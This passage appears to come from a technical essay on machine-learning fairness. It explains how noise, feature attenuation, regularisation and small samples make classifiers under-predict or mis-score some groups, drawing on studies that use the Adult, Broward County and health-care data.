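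The false positive rate is a poor guide to this kind of disadvantage. It is 9.4% in the group with the better feature and 8.9% in the group with the worse one, and at a distance of 0.5 it would be only 2.6%, because the classifier would label almost no one positive. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* shows the same thing with the Broward County scores. It merges low-risk and high-risk black defendants step by step and gives each merged set its average score. The false positive rate of black defendants falls as the scores become less informative, and it matches that of white defendants only when the AUC has dropped to 0.57 (0.5 is guessing).

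A group's features can be less informative because fewer of them were recorded. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) considers two groups drawn from the same population, one of which has all the features of the other and some more. It proves that the lowest achievable loss (average penalty for wrong predictions) is never higher for the group with more features, because a model can ignore the extra ones. The paper therefore compares groups by excess loss, which is a group's loss minus the lowest loss achievable for that group. That minimum covers only the models being considered, so a group's excess loss can be zero even if all of those models are too simple.

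In practice, it is hard to tell whether less informative data are the cause. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, trained a model on clinical notes from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict which patients would die in hospital. Its error rates for Hispanic and Black patients were very different, which their similar death rates, 10.3% and 10.9%, cannot explain. Less informative notes could explain the difference, as could the small number of Hispanic patients, 832 out of nearly 26,000.

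### Noise, bias and variance

To separate such explanations, Chen and colleagues split each group's error into three parts, adapting a decomposition by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. Suppose we draw many training sets of the same size from the same population and train a model on each. Every x then has two labels, the one the Bayes classifier gives and the one most of the trained models give.

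- The noise at x is the probability that the outcome differs from the Bayes classifier's label, which is min(η(x), 1 − η(x)).
- The bias at x is 1 if the majority label differs from the Bayes classifier's label, and 0 otherwise.
- The variance at x is the share of models that disagree with the majority.

Their Theorem 1 states that the expected error of a group is the sum of a noise term, a bias term and a variance term, each an average over the group's members. The average for noise and the one for variance carry weights, which a short calculation explains. Write m for the noise at x and p for the share of trained models that disagree with the Bayes classifier there. A model that agrees with it is wrong with probability m, and a model that disagrees is wrong with probability 1 − m. The expected error is

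(1 − p)m + p(1 − m) = (1 − 2p)m + p.

The last term, p, combines bias and variance. If most of the models predict the same class as the Bayes classifier, the bias is 0 and p equals the variance. Otherwise, the bias is 1 and p equals one minus the variance, so more disagreement among the models lowers p. The noise m is multiplied by 1 − 2p.

Take test band C, where 40% of applicants pass, and suppose one model in ten predicts a pass there. The expected error is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.42. The Bayes error in the band is 0.40, but the noise term is only 0.32 because it is weighted by 0.8. Chen and colleagues describe noise as independent of the learning algorithm, which is correct for the Bayes error itself. But the weight depends on how often the trained models agree with the Bayes classifier, so the noise term in a group's error is not quite a fixed property of the data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge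 this for yes-or-no labels in the supplement to *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* With squared error the weight is always 1, so the noise term does not depend on the trained models.

Each term corresponds to a different reason two groups can have unequal errors. A straight-line model may fit the pattern in one group but not the other, which is bias. There may be too few training cases from one group, which is variance. Or one group's members may be concentrated at values of x where outcomes are less certain, so even the optimal model makes more mistakes about them, which is noise. A more flexible model can reduce bias and more data can reduce variance, but only new features can reduce noise.

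### Noise among the positives

The decomposition also applies to false negative and false positive rates, and there the word "noise" changes its meaning. For the false negative rate, Chen and colleagues average over the group's actual positives only. With the Bayes classifier, the resulting noise term is the share of positives whose true probability lies below 1/2, which is simply its false negative rate. The total Bayes error mixes this with the corresponding term for negatives:

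Bayes error = b × false negative rate + (1 − b) × false positive rate.

In the bell-curve example, total noise is 0.30 × 0.427 + 0.70 × 0.094 = 0.19 for men and 0.11 × 0.740 + 0.89 × 0.016 = 0.10 for women. Men have about twice the total noise, but women have more noise in the false negative rate, 0.74 compared with 0.43 for men. Describing one group's outcomes as "noisier" is therefore incomplete without specifying the type of error.

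A false negative rate can also easily fall below its noise level, whereas no model can have a total error below the Bayes error. The Bayes classifier misses every future pass in band C. If one trained model in ten predicts a pass there, the expected false negative rate in the band drops from 1 to 0.9, but false positives increase.

### Why unequal noise rules out equal error

Proposition 1 of Chen and colleagues concerns two groups whose noise terms differ. No model can then have the same expected error in both groups unless it has more bias or variance than the Bayes classifier, or receives additional information. The proof takes two lines. If the errors are equal, then N₀ + B₀ + V₀ = N₁ + B₁ + V₁, with N, B and V for the noise, bias and variance terms of groups 0 and 1, and so

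N₁ − N₀ = (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁).

The Bayes classifier has no bias or variance, so the right-hand side of the equation is zero. The left-hand side is nonzero by assumption, so a model that satisfies the equation must have some bias or variance.

For total error, a more direct argument avoids the weights. No rule can push a group's error below that group's Bayes error, so if two groups have equal errors, both errors must be at least as large as the higher of the two Bayes errors. Starting from the best rule for each group, the errors can therefore be equalized only by raising the error of the group that is easier to predict. In the bell-curve example, a rule with equal error rates for men and women has to make at least ten more mistakes per hundred women than the best possible rule for women, and these extra mistakes do not reduce the errors for men.

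*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) extends this idea from error rates to any non-negative cost. Suppose a group makes up a share p of the population and its lowest achievable average cost is c. Let ε be the average cost for everyone else divided by the average cost for this group. The overall cost of any rule is then the group's average cost times p + (1 − p)ε. Since the group's average cost is at least c, the overall cost is at least εc when ε is at most 1, and at least (1 − p)εc when ε is larger. If the group is men and error rates are equal, so that ε is 1, the overall error is at least 19.4%, compared with 16.1% for the Bayes classifier. Than describes any decision rule as "either bad or unfair", which is strong wording for this example, where the two figures differ by about three percentage points.

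These results constrain under-prediction much less. A rule that labels everyone positive has a false negative rate of zero in every group, so equal false negative rates are always possible, and the lowest achievable cost in Than's theorem is zero if only false negatives are counted. Proposition 1 still implies that if the Bayes classifier's false negative rates differ between groups, a rule with equal rates is not the Bayes classifier, so it makes more mistakes overall. It may still find many more of the positives in the under-predicted group, and whether that is "worse" depends on how serious a missed positive is.

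Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate how much accuracy is lost by limiting the gap in true positive rates between two groups. They extend the Bayes error to the lowest error rate of any rule that keeps this gap within a chosen amount. The best such rule compares η(x) with a different threshold in each group. Their estimate needs only each person's group and a soft label, which is a probability instead of a yes-or-no label. On the Adult data, with soft labels from a simple trained model, the estimate was lower than the error of every competing method at the same level of inequality, as a true lower limit should be.

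### What trained models show on the Adult data

Chen and colleagues trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined, on 32,561 Adult records. They excluded sex from the model's inputs and set the threshold at 0.5.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 0.388 ± 0.026 | 0.448 ± 0.064 |
| False positive rate | 0.111 ± 0.011 | 0.033 ± 0.008 |
| US implied by these rates | 0.87 | 0.82 |

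The last row uses the formula that links the US score to the two error rates, with base rates of 30% for men and 11% for women. The score is 1 − 0.388 + 0.111 × 0.70/0.30 for men and 1 − 0.448 + 0.033 × 0.89/0.11 for women. Both are below 1, so the forest under-predicts high salaries for both sexes. The women's base rate of 11% is from Cunningham and Delany. Chen and colleagues put it at 10%, and using their figure would raise the women's US to 0.85. Women's false positive rate is less than a third of men's, but women have so many more negatives per positive that false positives equal about the same share of actual positives, 27% for women and 26% for men. The remaining difference in US comes from the false negative rates and is within the margins of error on the women's rates.

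This gap is far smaller than the one between 0.79 and 0.39 in the bell-curve example, partly because the features separate high-earning women from other women better than they separate high-earning men from other men. For bell curves, a cut with 11.1% of male negatives above it is 1.22 standard deviations above their mean, and a cut with 38.8% of male positives below it is 0.28 below their mean, so the two means are 1.5 standard deviations apart. The same calculation for women gives 2.0. In these data, women's low base rate widens the gap, and the better separation narrows it. The comparison is rough, because if the curves were exact, a Bayes classifier that knew each person's sex would have a US of only about 0.63 for women, well below the forest's 0.82. Withholding sex probably accounts for some of that difference, since it tends to raise women's scores.

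Men had a higher overall error rate, by 0.085 ± 0.069, and higher estimated Bayes error. Chen and colleagues projected from their learning curves that gaps of about 0.04 in false negative rates and 0.08 in false positive rates would remain even with unlimited data.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, tested how much of such gaps comes from variance. They trained 101 random forests on resampled versions of the Adult training data, and repeated this for ten train/test splits. When the forests voted, and gave no label to people on whom they disagreed too much, the gap in false negative rates between the sexes shrank from 6.3 points to 4.1. The differences between groups nearly vanished in all but two of their tasks. Adult by sex was one of the two, which suggests that variance is not the main cause of the gap between the sexes there.

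Their false negative rates, 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men, seem to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found the higher rate among women. But these figures appear to be shares of each whole group rather than of its positive members. Converted to shares of the whole group, the rates of Chen and colleagues become 4.9% for women and 11.6% for men. If so, men have more false negatives largely because more men are positive, and the remaining gap partly reflects the difference in base rates.

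Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, reached a compatible result by a different method. They estimated the best accuracy any classifier can have under a given fairness requirement, and treated the gap between that limit and a trained model's accuracy as removable by better modelling. On the Adult data and on criminal records from Broward County, the best existing methods for making classifiers fairer were already close to the limit. The limit was lower when the groups had different patterns of missing values.

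In 2025, Pfohl and colleagues found a similar pattern across racial and ethnic groups when they used more recent census data, from the American Community Survey, to predict who earned more than $50,000. Adding each person's group to the model's inputs improved its predictions only slightly, and differences in the groups' mix of features explained much of the difference in performance. The income task therefore resembled the case of the two groups of applicants with equal pass rates in each test band. When the researchers used the same survey to predict who had public health insurance, adding this information improved predictions for nearly every group, and the mix of features did not generally explain the differences in performance. Pfohl and colleagues caution that such a comparison cannot distinguish irreducible differences from a poor fit, because even a very bad group-blind model performs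 equally well across groups on people with identical features if their outcomes are equally likely.

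## How noisy features lower the scores of one group

A group's scores can be too low on average before anyone applies a threshold. The group-blind model in the previous section gave scores that were right for the population as a whole, but women's scores averaged above their base rate, so men's must have averaged below theirs. Feature noise, meaning random error in the features or omitted features, causes such errors even when the noise is the same for everyone and the training data are unlimited.

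### Why noise flattens the fitted line

Suppose that a student's final grade depends only on how much she knows at the start, and that the only record of this is an entrance test. Her result is her true level plus a random error, which reflects a good or bad day and averages zero. Some students with very high results know a great deal, and others know less but had a good day. Few had a bad day, because a bad day usually keeps a student out of the top results. On average, the true level of these students is therefore closer to the overall mean than their results are, so the best prediction of their grades is lower than their results suggest. Students with very low results are more likely to have had a bad day than a good one, so the best prediction for them is higher than their results suggest.

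Let z be the true level, u the error and x = z + u the test result, and let the grade be y = a + kz. If u is independent of z, then x and y vary together only through z, so their covariance is k × Var(z). The variance of x is Var(z) + Var(u). Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, divides the covariance by the variance of x, so the fitted slope is k × r, where

r = Var(z) ÷ (Var(z) + Var(u)).

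The number r lies between 0 and 1. It is the reliability of x, the share of the variation in x that comes from real differences between people. Statisticians call the flattening attenuation. The fitted line still passes through the point of averages, so the predictions are right on average over everyone, but they cover only a fraction r of any group's distance from the overall mean. The rest is the group's average error:

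average of (outcome − prediction) = (1 − r) × k × (group mean − overall mean),

where both means are means of z. A group above the overall mean gets predictions that are too low, and a group below it gets predictions that are too high. Leaving a feature out altogether amounts to infinite noise in it, with r equal to zero. Random error in the grades themselves would have no such effect, because it scatters the points above and below the same line.

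### The same noise, two groups

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, built an example in which nothing favours either group. The outcome equals z exactly, and the noise has variance 1 for everyone. In the lower group, z has mean 1 and variance 0.5. In the higher group, it has mean 4 and variance 1. The lower group makes up two thirds of the population. (The paper's text names the other group as the larger one, but its coefficients hold only this way round.)

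The overall mean is 2. The variance of z is 8/3, of which 2/3 comes from differences within the groups and 2 from the difference between their means. The variance of x is 11/3, so the reliability is (8/3) ÷ (11/3) = 8/11, and the fitted line is 6/11 + (8/11)x. On average, the line predicts 3.45 for the higher group, whose mean is 4, and 1.27 for the lower group, whose mean is 1.

Proposition 1 of Khani and Liang gives the general result for a group-blind linear model with unlimited data. With a single feature, the gap between the two groups' average errors is

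(1 − r) × |k| × |difference in group means|,

which here is 3/11 × 3 = 0.82. The proposition also covers squared error, a measure of overall accuracy. The difference in squared error between the groups depends on how much their variances differ and, when one group is larger, on the gap in average errors as well. If the groups have equal means, noise causes no gap in average error, however severe it is.

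A curve would fit this mixed population somewhat better than a line, but it could not eliminate the gap. At practically every value of x, the higher group's true values are higher on average than the lower group's, so a group-blind prediction that is right on average at x is too low for the higher group.

Proposition 2 shows that the model can close the gap if it receives group membership as a feature. In the example, the fitted line becomes 0.6 + 0.4x for the lower group and 2.4 + 0.4x for the higher one. The slope drops from 0.73 to 0.4 because true values vary less within a group than in the whole population, so noise makes up a larger share of the variation. The table shows the calculations for both models.

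| | Lower group | Higher group |
|---|---|---|
| True mean | 1 | 4 |
| Average prediction, group withheld | 1.27 | 3.45 |
| Average prediction, group included | 1 | 4 |
| Mean squared error, group withheld | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Mean squared error, group included | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Average prediction for people with z = 2.5, group withheld | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| Average prediction for people with z = 2.5, group included | 1.6 | 3.4 |

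Using group membership makes the predictions more accurate for both groups and right on average for each. But two people with the same true value now receive predictions that differ by 1.8 (last row), because the model relies on the group's mean wherever the noisy feature leaves the true value uncertain. Khani and Liang call this difference a counterfactual discrepancy. They acknowledge the objection that nobody can say what the same person would have been like with a different sex or race.

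The extra term also goes out of date. Suppose the lower group catches up and its mean rises to 4. The group-blind line then predicts 3.45 for both groups, so its error is the same for each. The model that uses group membership still adds 1.8 for the higher group only, so it predicts 4 for that group and 2.2 for the one that has caught up. A group with a history of low outcomes can therefore end up with scores far below its actual results. Retraining shrinks this gap only gradually. In Proposition 3 and a simulation with reweighted real data, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/K as K new batches of data join the old one.

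A third rule is to predict x itself, without shrinkage. In the example, this rule is right on average for both groups and treats people with the same z alike. Its mean squared error is 1, compared with 0.73 for the group-blind line and 0.40 for the model that uses group membership. The gap in average error thus comes from minimising squared error with a noisy feature.

### Which group gets the low scores

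The errors cancel across the whole population, so the smaller group has the larger average error. In the example, the higher group is half the size of the lower group, and its average error is twice as large (0.55 compared with 0.27). If one group made up 86% of the population, the other group's average error would be about six times as large.

The same happens with yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose people pass an examination exactly when they have a certain skill, and in both groups the record of this skill is wrong for 20% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. The groups are equally large, and 10% of the lower group and 40% of the higher group have the skill. A group-blind model gives everyone with a recorded skill a score of 0.57 and everyone else 0.08. These scores are calibrated in the population as a whole, but they average 0.21 in the lower group and 0.29 in the higher group,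 so a 30-point gap in pass rates becomes a 9-point gap in average scores. Among people with a recorded skill, 73% pass in the higher group and 31% in the lower group, although they all have the same score.

Noise in a group-blind model raises the average score of a minority with a low base rate, which partly offsets the under-prediction caused by a cutoff of 1/2. Scores come out too low only for minorities with a higher base rate than other people, such as a group that is more often ill or earns better grades.

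Khani and Liang tested the theory by adding noise to three real data sets, one of which they divided into groups in two different ways. They scaled every feature and outcome to a standard deviation of 1 and fitted linear models to 100 random splits. They either added equal noise to all features or removed features one by one.

| Data | Records | Outcome | Groups | Share of larger group | Gap in average outcome | Gap in average error as noise grew |
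|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US communities | 1,994 | Violent crime rate | Race | 50% | 1.10 | Rose |
| Law students | 20,798 | Final grade average | Race | 86% | 0.87 | Rose |
| Law students | 20,798 | Final grade average | Sex | 56% | 0.005 | Did not rise |
| School students | 649 | Final grade | Sex | 59% | 0.26 | Rose |

If noise wiped out every feature, a group-blind model would predict the overall mean for everyone, so the gaps in average error would equal the gaps in average outcome, measured in standard deviations. When the model received the group as a feature, the average errors stayed at zero and its weight on the group grew as noise increased. The real features were already imperfect and the true relations were not linear, so the experiment confirms the direction of the effect but does not show how much of it existed before the researchers added noise.

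### Statistical discrimination

Economists had found the same arithmetic half a century earlier, in hiring. In 1972 Edmund Phelps described employers who cannot observe a worker's skill and rely on a test score and the worker's group. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated his model. An employer who pays each worker the skill that he expects the worker to have pays

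(1 − r) × group mean + r × score.

With a reliability r of 0.6 and group means of 50 and 60, a worker whose true skill is 70 receives 62 on average if she belongs to the lower group and 66 if she belongs to the higher one. This 4-point gap is (1 − r) times the difference in group means, the term that Khani and Liang's model adds for the higher group. On average, each group still receives what its work is worth.

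Phelps considered unequal pay for equal scores to be discrimination. Aigner and Cain disagreed, arguing that a score matters only as a sign of skill. In their view, equal pay for equal scores would discriminate against the group with the higher mean, whose members are on average more productive at any given score. They acknowledged that a lower mean may result from discrimination in schooling, and that wages which match expected productivity need not be good social policy.

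If the two groups have equal average skill but the test is less reliable for one of them, that group's predicted skill rises less with its test scores. Its high scorers earn less than the other group's high scorers, its low scorers earn more, and average pay is the same in both groups. Phelps had assumed that the test was more reliable for Black workers. Aigner and Cain thought the opposite more plausible, because the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), used for college admission, predicted Black students' grades less reliably. Average pay is equal only if everyone is hired. If employers hire only applicants whose predicted skill is above average, and the test gives no information about one group's skills, they exclude that whole group, even though it is just as skilled.

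Aigner and Cain did not think that this explained most of the discrimination in real labour markets. Average pay can differ between equally skilled groups if employers dislike uncertainty and pay less to the group whose test scores are less reliable. But Black workers earned perhaps 10 to 30 percent less than white workers with the same schooling, which seemed too large a gap for employers' caution alone to explain. Large firms can spread such risks, the least cautious employers would bid up the lower wages, and such a gap would make it worthwhile to develop better tests.

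### Differential prediction in testing

In education, researchers asked whether admission tests predict grades equally well for every group. *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966) defined a test as biased against a group if its predictions are consistently too low for the group's members, and biased in the group's favour if they are consistently too high. The study compared Black and white students at three integrated colleges. At the two eastern colleges, the lines relating SAT scores to grades did not differ significantly between the groups. At the third, in the southwest, they did, and a single line fitted to both groups predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

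If Black students have lower average scores and the test is noisy, a line fitted to all students shrinks their predicted grades towards the higher overall mean, which tends to make the predictions too high. Later research on American admission tests has mostly found this pattern for Black students. For women it has mostly found that a line fitted to both sexes predicts lower first-year grades than they earn. Random error in the test cannot explain this, because women's average scores are not higher than men's, but an omitted feature could, since leaving out a feature has the same effect as infinite noise in it. If women more often have some quality that raises grades and that the test does not measure, the predictions for them will be too low.

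Measurement error also makes Cleary's definition harder to apply. In *Errors of Inference Due to Errors of Measurement*, Linn and Werts (1971) warned that comparisons that hold a score constant can lead to wrong conclusions if they ignore its error. *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model* lists work by Linn and Werts among the critiques of Cleary's approach.

A test with a reliability of 0.8 can measure two groups in the same way, with the same random error, and still be biased under Cleary's definition. If the groups differ by 10 points in average ability and grades depend only on ability, their regression lines lie 0.2 × 10 = 2 points apart on the ability scale. The lines would coincide if the test understated the lower group's ability by 2.5 points. Matching lines, such as those at the two eastern colleges, therefore do not prove that a test measures two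 groups alike.

The dispute is partly about what "test bias" means. Warne, Yoon and Price (2014) distinguish five meanings in *Exploring the Various Interpretations of "Test Bias"*, including unequal prediction and a mere difference in average scores.

### Right totals and shrunken differences

The neural classifier in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) shows the same shrinkage, because anything outside the sentence it is reading is an omitted feature. Its scores were calibrated on all the hand-labelled sentences together. They gave the correct overall total but understated the differences between groups of documents. The measured differences between party manifestos and news were 66% of their true size, and those between documents from different source languages were 37%. A true difference of ten percentage points between two languages would on average appear as less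 than four.

The calibrated averages could also mislead a researcher about which differences exist. In the experts' labels, nine of the 19 values differed significantly between manifestos and news. The averages showed significant differences for eight of those nine, but also for five of the other ten. The usual significance test accounts only for variation in which documents are sampled, so it doesn't catch systematic errors.

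A classic remedy for attenuation is to measure it on labelled data and divide by it. Applying this to the number of labels in each language raised the average size of the differences from 58% to 90% of the true size, but it also magnified the random errors, and the typical error of a single difference grew from 1.29 to 1.54 points. Calibrating the scores separately for each language worked better, reducing the typical error from 1.41 points with the common calibration to 0.90, but it required about 58 hand-labelled documents per language. Part of this gain may reflect labelling habits, since a different team labelled each language. One result was that 86% of the Hebrew sentences but only 30% of the French and English ones were labelled as carrying a value.

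### Audits of calibration within groups

An error that averages out over the population can also stay hidden within a group. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, look for such errors by grouping cases whose features predict the outcome in a similar way into pockets. They learn the pockets from one part of the data and compare the average prediction with the average outcome in each pocket on another part. In one test, two classifiers that detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays had no detectable overall error, but both predicted a share of positives 23 to 28 percentage points too low in a pocket that held 3% of the images.

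Modenesi and colleagues' main case is a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The data are synthetic records that researchers generated from real patients' records. Modenesi and colleagues converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, which averaged 1.35 per patient, close to the observed 1.36. But in a subgroup with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, which made up a third of all patients, the score predicted 0.78 conditions too few on average. In the four healthier subgroups, it predicted between 0.19 and 0.72 too many. Among the 3% of patients with the most earlier conditions, it predicted 4.3 conditions on average, and the patients had 7.7.

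Black patients in these records are sicker on average than white patients, and the score understated their conditions by 0.65 more. One reason is that nearly half of the Black patients' records were in the under-predicted pocket, compared with a third of the white patients'. The other is that, within that pocket, the score still understated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than white patients'. Shrinkage towards the mean would account for the concentration of Black patients in the pocket, but much of the remaining gap arose because the company had trained the score to predict medical costs, and Black patients incurred lower costs than equally ill white patients. Modenesi and colleagues compared two models that differed only in whether they were trained on costs or on conditions, and the Black–white gap was 0.47 smaller, at 0.13, in the model trained on conditions.

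One remedy is to give the model the group as a feature. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) tested this in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, on the same synthetic records with a model that predicts costs. Without race as a feature, Black patients had lower costs and more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. Adding race made the costs match at each score but widened the difference in chronic conditions.

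## What regularisation and small samples add

Unlike the Bayes classifier, a trained model learns from a limited number of cases, and its builders usually regularise it so that it does not memorise them. Both can change how many positives it predicts. Its shortfall in positive predictions is therefore the shortfall of the Bayes classifier with the same features, plus whatever learning adds. The added amount can be negative, because some badly trained models label more people positive than the Bayes classifier does.

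### How restraint lowers the count

A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training cases that do not recur in new ones. Measures to reduce overfitting are called regularisation. A builder can limit the number of leaves in a decision tree (the final groups into which the tree sorts people, each with one label), stop training early, or penalise large weights. An L2 penalty grows with the squares of the weights and shrinks them all. An L1 penalty, also called the lasso, grows with their absolute size and sets some of them to exactly zero. Too much of any of these measures makes the model underfit.

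Smaller weights make the scores vary less from person to person. The penalty usually doesn't apply to the model's constant term, so the average score still equals the base rate, but individual scores move towards it. If the base rate is below 1/2, fewer scores then exceed the threshold.

In the bell-curve example with a distance of 2, the exact formula for η(x) multiplies the feature by a weight of 2. Suppose a penalty halves this weight and the constant adjusts to keep the average score correct. The table shows the result for two groups with base rates of 30% and 11%, each with its own model.

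| Base rate | Weight | Labelled positive | US | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | exact | 26.9% | 0.90 | 86.1% |
| 30% | halved | 21.2% | 0.71 | 85.3% |
| 11% | exact | 7.1% | 0.65 | 92.5% |
| 11% | halved | 2.5% | 0.23 | 91.1% |

With the halved weight, the total shortfall in the first group is 8.8 percentage points. Exact scores would still give a shortfall of 3.1 points, and the penalty adds the other 5.7. Accuracy falls by less than one point. The penalty has a larger effect in the group with the lower base rate, where the US score drops by almost two thirds.

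Underfitting does not always lower the number of predicted positives. In the training-course example, a model that cannot distinguish band C from band D gives all 300 applicants in them a score of 160/300, or 0.53, and predicts 300 passes when only 240 applicants pass overall. If it also cannot distinguish band B from these two, all three bands score 0.37 and it predicts no passes.

### Few trees and many trees

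Cunningham and Delany tested the effect in 2020 with gradient boosting on the Adult data. Gradient boosting starts by giving everyone the same score, then adds small trees one at a time, each correcting part of the remaining error. After only a few trees, most scores are still close to the starting point. With 5 trees, the model predicted a high salary for 6% of the women, although 11% had one, giving a US score of about 0.55. With 50 trees the shortfall was smaller, but both models under-predicted high salaries overall, and more so for women.

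The two models had accuracies of 85% and 86%, so choosing between them by accuracy would show almost no difference. The test set had about 16,000 people, so one point of accuracy is about 160 people. The 5-tree model's shortfall among women is about 270 people. Labelling a woman negative when her true probability is 0.65 adds 0.3 expected errors, so doing this to 270 such women would lower accuracy by about half a point.

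Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, found the same pattern when they tracked XGBoost, a boosting program, on the Adult data as it added trees. The model identified 53% of the high-earning women in the test data at the first checkpoint and 60% at the second, with an overall test accuracy of 86.8% both times. With further training, it identified 85% of the high-earning women in the training data, but the share in the test data stayed between 59% and 60%, and overall test accuracy fell to 85.8%. The extra trees therefore cut the false negative rate among women by about seven points, after which the model was memorising the training data. Longer training did not reduce the remaining 40%, although more data or a different model might. The paper does not give the false positive rate for women, so its results are not enough to calculate a US score.

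On a second data set, regularisation made the model more accurate. Cunningham and Delany used seven features to predict which of 7,214 defendants from Broward County would reoffend. About 45% of all defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants, who made up a third of the records. A decision tree with 30 leaves predicted too few reoffenders, especially among white defendants, who benefited because a prediction of reoffending is undesirable. A less regularised tree, with 1,349 leaves, under-predicted reoffending by less but was less accurate on new cases.

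Cunningham and Delany describe the small tree as underfitted, but it is more accurate than the large tree and so probably closer to the Bayes classifier. The large tree predicts a more accurate number of positives, but this may be a result of noise. It has 1,349 leaves for about 4,800 training records, so a leaf holds three or four people on average. A tree with one person in each leaf gives every new case the outcome of a single similar person, which is positive with probability η(x). The expected number of predicted positives is then exactly right, but the individual predictions are poor. In the training-course example, such a tree would predict about 240 passes, for a US score of 1, and would be wrong about 26% of the applicants instead of 18%.

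Cunningham and Delany compared seven classifiers on two small data sets, one about students' knowledge and one about wholesale customers. To each they added an artificial minority group that made up 15% of the positives and 30% of the negatives. With the default settings of the software library scikit-learn, the decision tree, random forest and gradient boosting showed no shortfall. Nearest neighbours, naive Bayes, logistic regression and a neural network all predicted too few positives, and the shortfall was worse for the minority. A scikit-learn decision tree grows by default until its leaves are pure, so its good score may come from the noise effect just described. Cunningham and Delany warn against concluding that trees are free of the problem, since limiting their size may introduce it. The experiment's design also implies that each test set contained only about ten positive members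 of the minority, so one more or one fewer positive prediction for the minority changes its US score by about 0.1.

They then varied the strength of the L2 penalty in the neural network. Strong penalties produced a large shortfall in both data sets. When the minority made up 30% of both classes, and so had the same base rate as everyone else, its US score was about the same as the overall score. When it made up only 15% of the positives, its score was lower. This agrees with the bell-curve calculation, in which the same penalty causes a larger shortfall where positives are rarer.

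### The admissions experiment

In 2021, Blanzeisky and Cunningham used artificial data to vary one cause at a time. They generated 5,000 university applicants, split evenly between a favoured and a disadvantaged group. IQ scores were random between 80 and 120. SAT scores depended on IQ and group, and admission depended on the SAT score, both with some randomness. The favoured group had higher SAT scores on average and more admissions. The researchers trained seven kinds of classifier on 70% of the applicants and measured the US score on the rest, repeating each experiment twenty times.

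Adding more random noise to the IQ and SAT scores, which raises the Bayes error, increased the shortfall. Strengthening the regularisation of the four classifiers that have an explicit setting for it also increased the shortfall.

Blanzeisky and Cunningham attribute the first result to underfitting, arguing that noise forces a model to be simple. The experiment does not establish this, because the Bayes classifier's US score also falls as the features become less informative, as the bell-curve example showed. They generated the data themselves, so they could have computed η(x) and subtracted the Bayes classifier's shortfall from that of the trained models, but they compared the models only with the actual outcomes.

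Regularisation may still contribute to the shortfall. When features are noisy, a flexible model has more chance patterns to memorise, so a builder who tunes it on held-out cases will tend to choose stronger regularisation, which can further lower the number of predicted positives. This effect should fade as the training set grows, whereas the shortfall from class overlap remains. Each model's settings were chosen by balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, which gives a rare positive class as much weight as the common negative one. The shortfall is more notable because it appeared even though this criterion favours settings that find more positives.

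Newer evidence suggests that regularisation at ordinary strength adds little. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared tuned L2 penalties with no penalty and found that measures of the gaps between groups changed by less than 0.5% in most cases. L1 penalties sometimes widened the gaps, particularly when one group was much smaller. These measures compare groups with each other, not predicted positives with actual positives, so the benchmark qualifies the 2021 result but does not contradict it.

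### Small groups

In their third experiment, Blanzeisky and Cunningham varied the share of positives between 10% and 30%, and the representation of the disadvantaged group between 10% and 50%. The shortfall was largest when both were lowest. However, they write the second quantity using the notation for the group's base rate, and a lower base rate increases the shortfall even for the Bayes classifier.

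O'Neill and Costello, in *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning*, offer an explanation based on the number of cases alone. A model judges a new person by the few training cases that resemble her. If K of N such cases are positive, the share K/N is a poor estimate when N is small. If every value of the true probability is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate is

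(K + 1) ÷ (N + 2),

which lies closer to 1/2 than K/N does, especially when N is small.

O'Neill and Costello give an example with 80 people in the majority and 20 in the minority. In both groups 20% are positive, and one feature identifies the positives perfectly. The majority has 16 positive cases with the feature, so the estimated probability that a new person with the feature is positive is 17/18, or 0.94. The minority has four such cases, and the estimate is 5/6, or 0.83. They multiply these scores by the 20% of each group who have the feature to get predicted shares of 18.8% and 16.6%.

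Both scores are above 1/2, so a classifier still labels every person with the feature positive, and the US score is 1 in both groups. The formula never changes a label, because (K + 1)/(N + 2) exceeds 1/2 exactly when K/N does. It also gives people without the feature a score of 1/66 in the majority and 1/18 in the minority. Averaged over everyone in each group, the scores are 20.1% and 21.1%, slightly above the true 20%.

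Shrinkage can change labels when it pulls scores towards a low base rate instead of 1/2. Suppose the model's prior counts as ten cases, two of them positive. The estimate is (16 + 2)/(16 + 10) = 0.69 for the majority and (4 + 2)/(4 + 10) = 0.43 for the minority. The classifier finds every positive in the majority and none in the minority, although the feature predicts the outcome perfectly in both groups. *Robust inference for risk heterogeneity under group imbalance* (2026) reports a related effect in simulations, where a lasso penalty biased an estimate towards zero and this bias shrank as the minority sample grew. Some bias remained without the penalty because of errors in a component learned from the majority.

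O'Neill and Costello also analyse the threshold, under which a tree's leaf is labelled positive only when more than half of its cases are positive. If positives fall into leaves at random and the base rate is 30%, this happens for 30% of leaves with one case, 22% of leaves with three, 16% of leaves with five and 3% of leaves with 21. The shortfall in positive predictions grows with the size of the leaf, and leaves with one case have none. In this part of their account, the shortfall comes from class overlap, and small samples mask it.

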